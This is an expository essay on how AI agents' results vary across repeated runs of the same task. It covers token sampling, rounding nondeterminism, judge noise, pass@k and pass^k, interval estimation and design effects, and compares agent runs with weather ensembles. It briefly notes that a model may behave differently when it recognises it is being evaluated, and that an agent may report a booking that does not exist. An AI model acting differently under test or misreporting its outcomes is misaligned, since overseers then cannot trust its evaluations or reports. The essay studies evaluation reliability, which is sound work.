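# Repeated runs of AI agents as forecasts and as warning signs

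## What varies when an agent repeats a task

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task on its own. It might open files, run commands, look up bookings or write to customers, and it continues until it judges the task complete. An agent given the same task twice may succeed once and fail once, so evaluators have agents repeat tasks, from five to several hundred times, and study how the outcomes vary.

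The spread in an agent's results across repeated attempts has two possible uses. The first is as a forecast. If an agent handles a refund correctly in nine attempts out of ten, perhaps it will do so for about nine in ten real customers. The second is as a warning sign. If the attempts at one task disagree, perhaps a person should look at that task before anyone relies on the agent there. Evidence that the spread works for one use doesn't show that it works for the other. Both uses depend on what makes the attempts differ.

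### One task, two endings

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) follows one such pair of attempts token by token. The task comes from SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real requests to software developers. This request, made to the developers of the Python web framework Django, is to let programs loop directly over the pages that Django's Paginator class creates from a long list. Automated unit tests determine whether the agent's change works.

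The researchers gave the task to Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized open-weight model, running in nano-agent, a scaffold they built. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model only produces text, and the scaffold finds the commands in that text, runs them and returns the results. Bjarnason and colleagues count the model and scaffold together as the agent, which makes sense because the scaffold can greatly affect performance. The coding model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the benchmark's tasks in nano-agent and 34.9% in another scaffold, R2E-Gym.

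A run, or rollout, is one complete attempt by an agent at a task, from first prompt to final outcome. The outcome is the state of things when the run ends, which may differ from what the agent reports. In an example from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a flight-booking agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

Both runs of the Paginator task used temperature 0. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is, and at 0 the software always takes the most likely one. Two runs at temperature 0 should therefore be identical, but these matched only for the first 93 tokens. At the 94th, the first run began to write about searching for the Paginator class, and the second about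 checking the Django source code. The first run then searched a single file, whose path the model had guessed correctly, but it failed because it inserted the new method at a spot where it broke Python's syntax. The second run searched a whole directory, read more of the code, put the method in the right place and passed.

Neither wording looks like a mistake. But each token depends on all the tokens before it, so a changed word shifts the odds of the next command, and a changed command returns different results to the model. One pair of runs isn't enough to establish that the wording determined the result, since many later choices also differed. Testing that would require restarting many runs from each wording and comparing success rates. An evaluator who had tried the task only once would have recorded either a success or a failure, without knowing that the other was possible. Over the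 whole benchmark, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

### How chance gets in

Token sampling is the most familiar source of variation between runs. At any temperature above 0, the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A sampling seed is the number that starts this random process, and it affects one run. With the model DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median pair of runs first differed at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and at token 56 at temperature 0.

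A training seed, unlike a sampling seed, starts the random processes of training, such as setting the initial weights and the order of the data. A different training seed produces a different model, so even a thousand runs of one model don't show how a retrained version would behave. Papers often refer only to "random seeds", leaving the reader to work out which kind. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times "with different random seeds", which are sampling seeds. They also set the temperature to 0 so that any remaining variation would come from sources other than sampling. Reasoning models don't offer this setting, so the researchers kept the defaults for those models, and their runs also varied because of sampling.

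The variation that remains at temperature 0 comes mostly from rounding. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. If two tokens are nearly tied for most likely, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size (the number of requests that the hardware processes together). One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied across the twelve with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format, but did not vary in 32-bit arithmetic.

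In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab argued that the order of addition changes between runs on the same machine because the batch size changes. A server groups each request with whatever other users have sent at that moment, and the size of the group determines how the hardware splits up its sums. The lab rejected the common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues repeat, that parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order, because the same calculation on the same inputs gives identical results every time. It asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next one, 992 went on to name "Queens, New York" as the birthplace and 8 "New York City". After the lab rewrote the arithmetic routines so that batch size no longer affected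 the results, all 1,000 texts were identical.

A later experiment supports the lab's account, at least for small models. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, processed the same texts alone, alone again, and in a batch of 32. Repeating the texts alone never changed the top token. Batching changed it at 62 of 32,640 steps. If g is the gap between the scores of the two leading tokens and δ the shift that batching causes in that gap, the choice flips when g + δ falls below zero, and all 62 flips occurred where g was under 0.05. The rate sounds negligible, but agents write thousands of tokens. If flips struck independently at that rate, about 85% of 1,000-token texts would contain at least one. (The rate comes from one very small model reading ordinary text, so this only gives the scale.)

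Operators can now switch off this source of variation, but doing so slows the work down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, the deterministic version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes a similar option for SGLang, a widely used serving system. Determinism helps with debugging, but it would not have made the Paginator agent dependable. The agent would have produced the same one of its two endings every time, and the evaluator would never have learned that a rounding error could lead to the other.

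Tools and environments can add variation of their own, but not all do. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a customer-service benchmark in which a fixed program updates the database, so the same command on the same records always has the same effect. Coding benchmarks are less predictable. They usually run each attempt in a container, a sealed-off share of a computer's memory and processing power. Anthropic found that its set-up killed a container as soon as it exceeded its allotment, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

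Tasks also drift over months as the outside software they rely on changes. Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line work, revised 28 tasks in May 2026, and the largest gains came on tasks where drift, mismatched resources or faulty specifications had caused the failures. Several tasks that no agent had solved became solvable. A memory spike makes runs disagree, but a broken task makes them all fail, so outcomes alone can't distinguish it from a task that is too hard for the agent. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since recalibrated its limits on time, processors and memory, which reduced timeouts and errors.

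When a task involves a customer, a second language model often plays the customer from a script. τ-bench samples this model's messages, so the agent faces a slightly different conversation in each run. Yao and colleagues intended this variation because real customers also phrase the same request in different ways. The simulated customer can also make mistakes. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an annotator checked 100 runs and judged the simulated user to be at fault in 10, some of which may be counted against the agent.

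### Agent noise and judge noise

The last source of variation is the grading, which happens outside the run. Many benchmarks use a language model as judge, and its verdict on an identical record can change from one grading to the next. Unit tests and database comparisons give the same verdict on the same result each time.

MM-ToolSandBox, a benchmark from Apple, provides rare separate measurements of the variation between full runs and the variation from the judge alone. In its 258 scenarios, an agent must act on images that a user sends. A Claude model judges each run on five criteria, all of which the run must meet. When Ma and colleagues repeated the whole benchmark three times for two models, the success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. When they had the judge score one fixed set of records three times, the standard deviations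 were 0.95 and 0.79 points.

The first pair of numbers includes judge noise as well as agent noise, because the judge also scored the repeated runs. The second pair measures judge noise alone. If the two sources are independent, their variances add, so subtracting the judge's variance from the total should leave the variance due to the agent and the simulated user. For GPT-5.4, this gives a standard deviation of √(1.21² − 0.95²), or about 0.75 points, which is less than the judge's 0.95. For Kimi 2.6, it gives a negative variance, which is impossible. Three repeats are too few for a reliable estimate. With normally distributed scores, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three values runs from about half the estimate to six times it. These figures support only the conclusion that judge noise is not negligible compared with agent noise.

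Repeating the judge also doesn't reveal its bias, because adding runs reduces noise but leaves a consistent bias unchanged. When Ma and colleagues rescored the same Claude 4.5 Opus records with judges from other companies, the success rate rose from 48.8% to 53.5% with a Gemini judge and 58.5% with a Qwen judge. On a sample of 100 runs, the default judge passed 34, while the majority of three human experts passed 44.

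### Counting successes

For a given agent under fixed conditions, each task has a success probability p, the long-run share of runs in which the agent succeeds. Three common scores average some function of p over all the tasks in a benchmark:

- pass@1 is the average of p, the chance that one run succeeds.
- pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.
- pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the average of pᵏ, the chance that all k runs succeed.

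Two agents can have the same average success rate but vary in different ways. For example, one agent might always solve the first of two tasks and never the second, while another solves each task half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first agent's pass@3 (at least one success in three runs) and pass^3 (success in all three) are also 50%, but the second agent's are 87.5% and 12.5%. The second agent's results differ between runs of the same task. This within-task variance equals p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of solving the task. The first agent has only between-task variance, which is the variation in p from one task to another.

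We can't observe p directly, so we estimate pass^k from repeated runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the standard estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. This is the fraction of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). With 7 successes in 10 runs, the estimate of pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.7 would give 34%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

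The older of the two, pass@k, comes from code generation, where unit tests can identify a working program among several tries. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k in June 2024 for work such as customer service, where reliability matters more than an occasional success. GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, solved about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had had the same 0.61 probability of success, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so the agent must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others. *SEATauBench* (2026), an adaptation of τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by pass@1 to measure how much of an agent's single-run success remains when tasks are repeated.

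### Calibration and discrimination

A forecast needs calibration, which means that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events given a 10% probability, for example, should happen about one time in ten. A warning sign needs discrimination, which is how well a signal separates failures from successes. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means perfect separation.

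Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and succeeds on 70. A signal that gives every task a 70% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it is no use for deciding which tasks to check. A second signal gives 99% to each of the 70 successes and 95% to each of the 30 failures. Its AUROC is 1, and checking every task rated below 97% would catch all 30 failures. It is still a very poor forecast, because the tasks it rated at 95% all failed. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), reflects both calibration and how well a signal separates successes from failures. Lower is better, and the first signal scores 0.21 while the second scores 0.27, so the second ranks worse even though it identifies every failure.

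Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence after each task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination did not improve on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

Disagreement between runs does not warn of consistent failure, in which all or nearly all runs of a task end in the same wrong outcome. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues use for consistency shows why. For each task they compute (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the observed share of successes. Three successes in five runs give 0.04, while five in five and none in five both give 1.

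The frequency of a behaviour in tests predicts its frequency in real use only to the extent that real tasks resemble the tested ones and the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises that it is, or may be, in a test. Any difference between the tested and real tasks is a distribution shift, and researchers call the model's recognition of a test evaluation awareness.

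## When frequencies across runs are valid probabilities

An evaluator who has watched an agent fail k times in n runs would like to conclude that it will fail in about k/n of real cases. That follows only if four conditions hold:

1. The tested situations are a random draw from the situations the agent will meet in use.
2. The system doesn't change. The model, scaffold, tools and settings stay as they were in the test.
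3. The runs are independent, so a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more likely.
4. The measure captures the outcome that people care about.

### How the conditions fail

The random draw is the hardest requirement to meet. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that a benchmark's questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. This assumption makes it possible to calculate error bars, but people don't build benchmarks that way. SWE-Bench-Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 Python repositories, which are not a random sample of the world's software. Even within the benchmark, the method of drawing tasks affects the score. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 40 tasks from it, using the published results of 129 systems. Choosing repositories with equal probability, and then tasks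 within them, lowered the average score by 3 to 4 percentage points compared with the full benchmark.

If the evaluator knows the real mix of requests, they can easily correct for a test that used a different mix by weighting each kind's failure rate by its real share. Suppose a refund agent fails on 2% of simple requests and 30% of disputed ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 16%. If 95% of real requests are simple and the rest are disputed, the rate in use will be 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30%, or 3.4%. The evaluator can't use this method to find the failure rate for a kind of request that the test left out.

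Operators can only partly control whether a system stays the same between runs. After a new model version, a rewritten prompt or an added tool, the count from earlier runs describes a different agent. Outside services also change over time, as they did for Terminal-Bench. An agent can behave differently when it recognises that it is being evaluated, even if nobody has changed a setting.

Measurement errors do the most harm when failures are rare. If an agent fails in 1 run in 1,000 and the judge wrongly reports a failure in 1% of good runs, the recorded failure rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. It is just as easy to miss a real failure. For example, a code change that leaks passwords will pass its unit tests if none of them covers the leak.

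Dependence between runs usually leaves k/n correct on average but makes it much less precise than it looks.

### From a count to an interval

When the conditions hold, k follows the binomial distribution. If p is now the probability of the outcome the evaluator counts, the chance of seeing it exactly k times in n runs is C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The observed share p̂ = k/n is an unbiased estimate of p, with standard error √(p(1 − p)/n). The textbook 95% interval replaces p with p̂ in the standard error and extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p̂. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve.

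With few runs, the textbook 95% confidence interval can be nonsensical. For an agent that handles nine out of ten refunds correctly, it extends from 71% to 109%. If the agent gets all ten right, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that ten runs are enough to prove the agent perfect. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulated results with known success rates to check how often such intervals contain the true value. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval did so only 92.5% of the time.

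*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends either the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, or a Bayesian interval for small samples. The 95% Wilson interval contains every success probability p for which |p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), where p̂ is the observed share of successes in n runs. Because the standard error is calculated from each candidate p and not from p̂, the interval doesn't shrink to zero width when every run succeeds or every run fails. Nine successes in ten runs give a range of 60% to 98%, so the agent could still fail two times in five. With 90 successes in 100 runs, the range is 83% to 94%.

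Zero failures is the case that evaluators most want to interpret, and surgeons have faced the same problem. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, drew their profession's attention to a rule that the statistician James Hanley had published in 1983. If the event has probability p, the chance of never seeing it in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for n above about 30. This is the rule of three. Zero failures in 100 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, and showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. (The rule gives a one-sided limit. A two-sided exact interval for 0 in 100 reaches 3.6%.)

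Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series had reported a patient dying or losing a limb from a major blood-vessel injury, but the upper limits on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. The researchers called it "premature or even irresponsible" to recommend a technique based on one such series.

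The upper limit is a poor best guess, though. Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make these effects seem more common than they are. An evaluator who multiplies 3% by a million customers and predicts 30,000 disasters makes a similar mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using the whole range of plausible rates, weighted by what the analyst knew beforehand, because "it is better to be candid than conservative". This weighting, called the prior, affects the estimate. After 0 failures in 100 runs, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an expected rate of 1.0%, while another common default, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.5%.

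### Why the spread of a yes/no outcome adds nothing

If we score each run 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the average over many runs is p. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the average of the squares is also p, so the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p), which depends only on p.

The variance is less informative than p because it is the same for p and 1 − p. An agent that deletes a customer's records in 1% of runs and one that deletes them in 99% both have a variance of 0.0099. Variance is highest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5, so an alarm based on it would respond most strongly to an agent that fails half the time. It would barely respond to a rare disaster or to consistent failure, both of which an evaluator would badly want to catch.

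The order of the results can reveal a change in the system that the count doesn't show. If an agent passes its first 50 runs and fails the next 50, the count is 50 in 100, but the most likely explanation is that something changed halfway through. Timestamps are an easy way to check whether the system stayed the same.

When outcomes can take more than two values, their spread adds information that the average doesn't give. For a score between 0 and 1 with average μ, the variance can be anything from 0 to μ(1 − μ), reaching the maximum only if every score is 0 or 1. Miller found that the Llama 3 technical report had used the yes/no formula for fractional scores too, which tends to make the confidence intervals too wide. Costs have no fixed upper limit, so their average doesn't limit their variance. An agent that spends $2 on every run and an agent that spends $1 on 99 runs and $101 on the hundredth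 have the same average cost, but only the second can leave its operator with a $101 bill for a single run.

Variation in an agent's actions and wrong answers also provides information that its success rate doesn't. Two agents might correctly approve the same ten refunds, but one checks the customer's identity every time and the other in only six runs. That inconsistency is a reason to look at the second agent. Similarly, ten runs with the same wrong answer probably have a different cause from ten runs with ten different wrong answers, though the success rate is zero in both cases.

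### Two agents with the same score

Two agents can both have a pass@1 of 50% on the same 100 tasks. A coin-flipper solves each task with probability 0.5, while a specialist always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. If each agent attempts every task once, we can't tell them apart from their scores.

They differ when someone repeats the whole benchmark. Let pᵢ be the success probability on task i. If results on different tasks are independent, the variance of a single-run score over N fixed tasks is

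Var(score) = (1/N²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = (1/N) × (average of pᵢ − average of pᵢ²) = (pass@1 − pass^2)/N.

The last step holds because pass^2 is the average of pᵢ². For the coin-flipper, pass^2 is 25%, so the variance is 0.25/100 and the standard deviation is 5 percentage points. For the specialist, pass^2 is 50%, so the variance is zero and every repetition scores exactly 50.

This identity can be checked against published results. If v = p(1 − p), then pass@5 − pass^5 is five times the average of v(1 − v) across tasks. Since v never exceeds 1/4, the average of v must lie between 1/5 and 4/15 of that gap. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, Bjarnason and colleagues report a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. Over 500 tasks, this predicts a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.2 points between repetitions, and they observed 1.1. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the prediction is 1.2 to 1.4 and the observed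 value is 1.5, which is well within the error of an estimate from ten repetitions. If every task had the same success probability, the standard deviation would have been more than 2 points for both agents.

The specialist's score is perfectly repeatable only on those 100 tasks. On 100 new tasks from the same source, the number that the specialist can solve varies by chance, so its score has a standard deviation of 5 points, the same as the coin-flipper's. Repeating a fixed benchmark measures how much the score varies across runs of the same tasks. A forecast for real customers must also account for the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which no number of repeats can measure.

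### More tasks or more repeats

Miller splits the uncertainty along the same line. With n tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nK),

where σ_b² is the between-task variance and σ_w² the average within-task variance. More repeats shrink only the second term. Miller's example is a benchmark whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes σ_b² equal to 1/12 and σ_w² equal to 1/6. Two runs per task cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

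If the budget is fixed at B = nK runs, the second term is σ_w²/B however the runs are split, and the first is smallest when n is as large as possible. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) compare ways to split 400 runs, assuming five times as much variance between tasks as within them. Four runs on each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 runs on each of 10 tasks. By the same formula, one run on each of 400 tasks lowers it by another 47%.

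They describe a ratio of five as typical, but their own measurements correspond to ratios of 0.4 to 3.4. They ran several agents up to 64 times per question on GAIA and on FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that require several documents. The share of variance between tasks, called the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. The advice still holds, since even at a ratio of 0.4 the wider split has a standard error about 61% lower.

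The fixed-budget argument also leaves out the cost of writing each new task, building its environment and checking its grading. If a new task costs as much as c runs, the best number of repeats per task is about √(c × σ_w²/σ_b²), a standard result in survey sampling. With c = 100 and an intraclass correlation of 0.63, that is about eight. Once an evaluator has used every task in a benchmark, only repeats can reduce the noise further. Repeats are also the right choice when the question is about those particular tasks, because σ_b² then no longer adds to the error.

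Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance between runs. Suppose a model answers true/false questions with success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, each probability above one half becomes 1 and each below becomes 0. This eliminates the within-task variance but triples the between-task variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. The variance of a single-run score is 1/4 in both cases, but at temperature 0 averaging repeated runs no longer reduces it. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. If the probabilities range evenly from 1/3 to 1, temperature 0 raises the expected score from 67% to 75% without any gain in the model's knowledge.

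An evaluator who wants to know about individual tasks needs repeated runs of each one. One run per task can't distinguish an agent that succeeds half the time on every task from one that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, and the standard estimate of pass^k needs at least k runs of each task. Detecting rare failures takes far more runs. If an agent has a 1% chance of a harmful action in one situation, it takes 299 runs of that situation to have a 95% chance of seeing the action at least once. Spreading the runs over many tasks doesn't substitute for this. One failure in 1,000 tasks, each run once, could come from an agent with a 0.1% failure rate on every task or from one that always fails on a single task, and the two problems need quite different remedies. When behaviour is too rare to count directly, some researchers extrapolate from the most extreme results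 they observed.

### When runs share a cause

Suppose m runs each have variance v and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is (v/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]. The term in brackets is called the design effect in survey sampling, and dividing m by it gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. Even a small correlation matters when m is large. With r = 0.05, 100 runs are about as informative as 17 independent ones, and adding more runs can never raise that number above 1/r, or 20. Applying this correction to the rule of three roughly raises the ceiling after 100 clean runs from 3% to about 16%.

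Repeated runs of one task are the most obvious group of related runs. When they are used to estimate performance across all possible tasks, two runs of the same task are correlated, and r is the intraclass correlation. Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of GAIA's 26 hardest questions and measured an r of 0.629. The design effect is 1 + 63 × 0.629, or about 41, so the 1,664 runs give about as much information as 41 independent ones. The formula in their methods section treats all the runs as independent and would put the accuracy at 44.2% ± 2.4 points. The correct interval is the one in their results, 28.1% to 60.4%. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers as if they were independent.

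Different tasks can be related too. Miller measured the effect on standard errors with Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The standard error was 0.44 points when the calculation treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when it allowed for shared passages. On MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into many languages, the same kind of adjustment raised it from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

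Qiu tested whether the design effect can predict such losses before anyone runs the evaluation. The GSM-Symbolic benchmark generates many variants of a school mathematics problem from one template. A small Qwen model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each. The usual 95% interval was as narrow in the second case as in the first, and contained the true score only 51% of the time. For templates, r was about 0.74, so the design effect for groups of ten is 7.7, and the standard error should grow by a factor of √7.7, or 2.8. This raises the naive standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2.

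Tasks from the same code repository resemble each other much less. On SWE-Bench-Verified, Qiu found a median r of 0.034, and much of that reflected differences in difficulty. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. When all 40 came from a single repository, the tasks contained no information about how repositories differ, so an interval that resampled whole repositories had no width and never contained the true score. Qiu fixed this by taking r from ten earlier systems' results, which restored coverage to about 95%.

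Agents in use can share causes of failure that no benchmark contains. A faulty software update or an outage at a common supplier hits thousands of runs on the same day, and agents that exchange messages or files can pass on mistakes. If 1% of runs fail independently, a company with 1,000 runs a day can plan for about ten failures a day, but it needs a different plan if every run fails on one day in a hundred, even though k/n is equally accurate over a year in both cases.

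### Spread as a forecast of error in weather prediction

Weather services have used spread to predict error for longer than anyone else. *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (2018) describes the 25 years of ensemble forecasts that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had issued by then. An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same period. *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (2013) describes an ECMWF ensemble of 50 members, which differ through changes to the starting conditions and to the model's treatment of physical processes. Because these changes are assigned at random, the members are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels makes no statistical difference.

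For a yes/no event such as rain, the natural forecast is the share of members in which it rains, which is k/n again. Spread comes into its own with quantities such as temperature and pressure. In a perfect ensemble, the real atmosphere behaves like one more member. If M members and the real value all vary independently around the same centre with variance σ², the ensemble's average has variance σ²/M, and its error has variance σ²(1 + 1/M). The typical error should therefore equal the spread times √((M + 1)/M). *GenCast* (2023), which introduced an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, uses this result to define a spread/skill ratio:

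spread/skill ratio = √((M + 1)/M) × spread / (root-mean-square error of the ensemble average).

A perfect ensemble has a ratio of spread to error of 1. Below 1, it is under-dispersed, meaning its members' forecasts are closer to one another than to the actual outcome. If errors are normally distributed and the ratio is 0.5, a range meant to contain the truth 95% of the time would contain it only about 67% of the time. Bias complicates the diagnosis because it also lowers the ratio, for example when every member's forecast is two degrees too warm.

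Current systems come close to the ideal for many variables. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports average ratios of 0.96 to 0.97 over days 1 to 10 for five of its AI ensemble's six main variables, and 0.92 for air temperature near the ground. But at the moment the forecast starts, the ratios are only 0.43 to 0.68. The ECMWF ensemble is within a few percent of 1 from day 3 onwards for everything except temperature near the ground. Rain is harder, and having many members doesn't solve the problem, because more members give a better estimate of the ensemble's own spread, which may still be too small. In *CW3E's West-WRF 200-member Ensemble* (2024), the ensemble was under-dispersed for rainfall one and three days ahead, and its spread matched its error only by day 6.

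The average ratio of spread to error can also look good when errors cancel, as when an ensemble has half the correct spread on some days and twice the correct spread on others. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) shows that average spread can equal average error in an unreliable ensemble. Forecasters often add a rank histogram, which counts how often the observation falls below all the members, between the lowest two, and so on. A U shape suggests too little spread and a flat shape suggests reliability, but *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* warns that unreliable ensembles can also produce flat histograms.

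Predicting which forecasts will go wrong is harder than getting the average right. An ensemble's spread estimates the expected size of the error, but the error on a given day is a single draw from a distribution. The American Meteorological Society's *Spread skill correlation* explains that the correlation between spread and error may therefore be rather low even in a perfect model. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, add that the correlation should be larger where spread varies a lot from day to day, and that spread is most useful when it is extremely large or small. NOAA's *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts* describes a simplified atmospheric model in which the logarithm of the spread had a standard deviation above 0.28 in the most variable regions. If spread is lognormal and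 errors are normal, a standard deviation of 0.28 limits the correlation between spread and absolute error to about 0.34 for a perfect ensemble. This limit never exceeds 0.80, however much the spread varies.

Forecasters can correct an ensemble's spread statistically after the event. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) examined temperature forecasts for the western United States and flow forecasts for the Brahmaputra river. Correction made the spread as reliable as a perfect ensemble's, but removed some of the information in how the spread varied from case to case.

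Repeated runs of an agent have one advantage over a weather ensemble, since they use the actual agent rather than a simulation. But weather services deliberately vary inputs such as the starting temperature, because measurements can be wrong, and repeated runs of an identical prompt leave out most variation of this kind. For the spread to reflect real use, an evaluator would also have to vary the customer's wording, the state of the records and the reliability of the tools within the range the agent will encounter. Weather services also learn within days what the weather did, so they can detect when their spread is too small. An operator who never learns how the real refunds turned out can't calculate a spread/skill ratio.

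## How much benchmark scores change between identical runs

When researchers repeat a benchmark under identical conditions, an agent's score typically changes by a point or two. Results on individual tasks are much less stable. In experiments that report both, agents succeeded in some runs and failed in others on a tenth to more than a third of the tasks.

### Sixty thousand coding runs

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open-weight models from 2025: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for coding) and Devstral-2, a much larger coding model from Mistral. They ran each model in two scaffolds, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, 0 and the setting its developers recommend. They repeated each of the twelve configurations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. The table gives the average score over the ten repetitions,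 in percent, and the standard deviation, in percentage points.

| Agent | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B in nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
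| Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

These standard deviations correspond to the ranges of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst repetitions, and are large enough to reverse a close ranking. In R2E-Gym, at the recommended temperatures, Devstral-2 averages half a point more than DeepSWE-preview, but an evaluator who ran the benchmark once for each would see DeepSWE-preview ahead about 40% of the time. This much noise doesn't seem unique to this set-up, since Bjarnason and colleagues cite another team that found a median standard deviation of 1.2 points on the same benchmark.

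Temperature 0 did not make the scores repeatable. The standard deviation rose in four of the six pairs and was unchanged in the other two. The rise may be due to chance. Pooled over the six pairs, the variance was about 1.5 times as large at temperature 0, and a difference that large would occur about one time in six if temperature had no effect. The drop in performance is much clearer. DeepSWE-preview, whose developers recommend a temperature of 1.0, lost 11 points in nano-agent and 15 in R2E-Gym. Runs still diverged early at temperature 0, with the median pair of runs differing within the first 1% of tokens.

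Independent luck on each task is enough to explain nearly all of this noise. For two of the agents, predictions based on pass@5 and pass^5 came close to the observed standard deviations. A looser check covers all twelve configurations. If tasks vary independently, an agent with average score r on 500 tasks has a standard deviation of at most √(r(1 − r)/500), reached only if every task has the same success probability. All twelve are below this limit. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature 0 comes closest, with 1.8 points against a limit of 1.9. Some tasks are surely harder than others, so independent luck should have produced a smaller standard deviation, and a shared cause such as a server fault may have moved many tasks together. But ten repetitions are too few to establish this, because the 95% interval for that standard deviation runs from 1.2 to 3.3 points. A modest shared cause could easily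 go undetected in these results.

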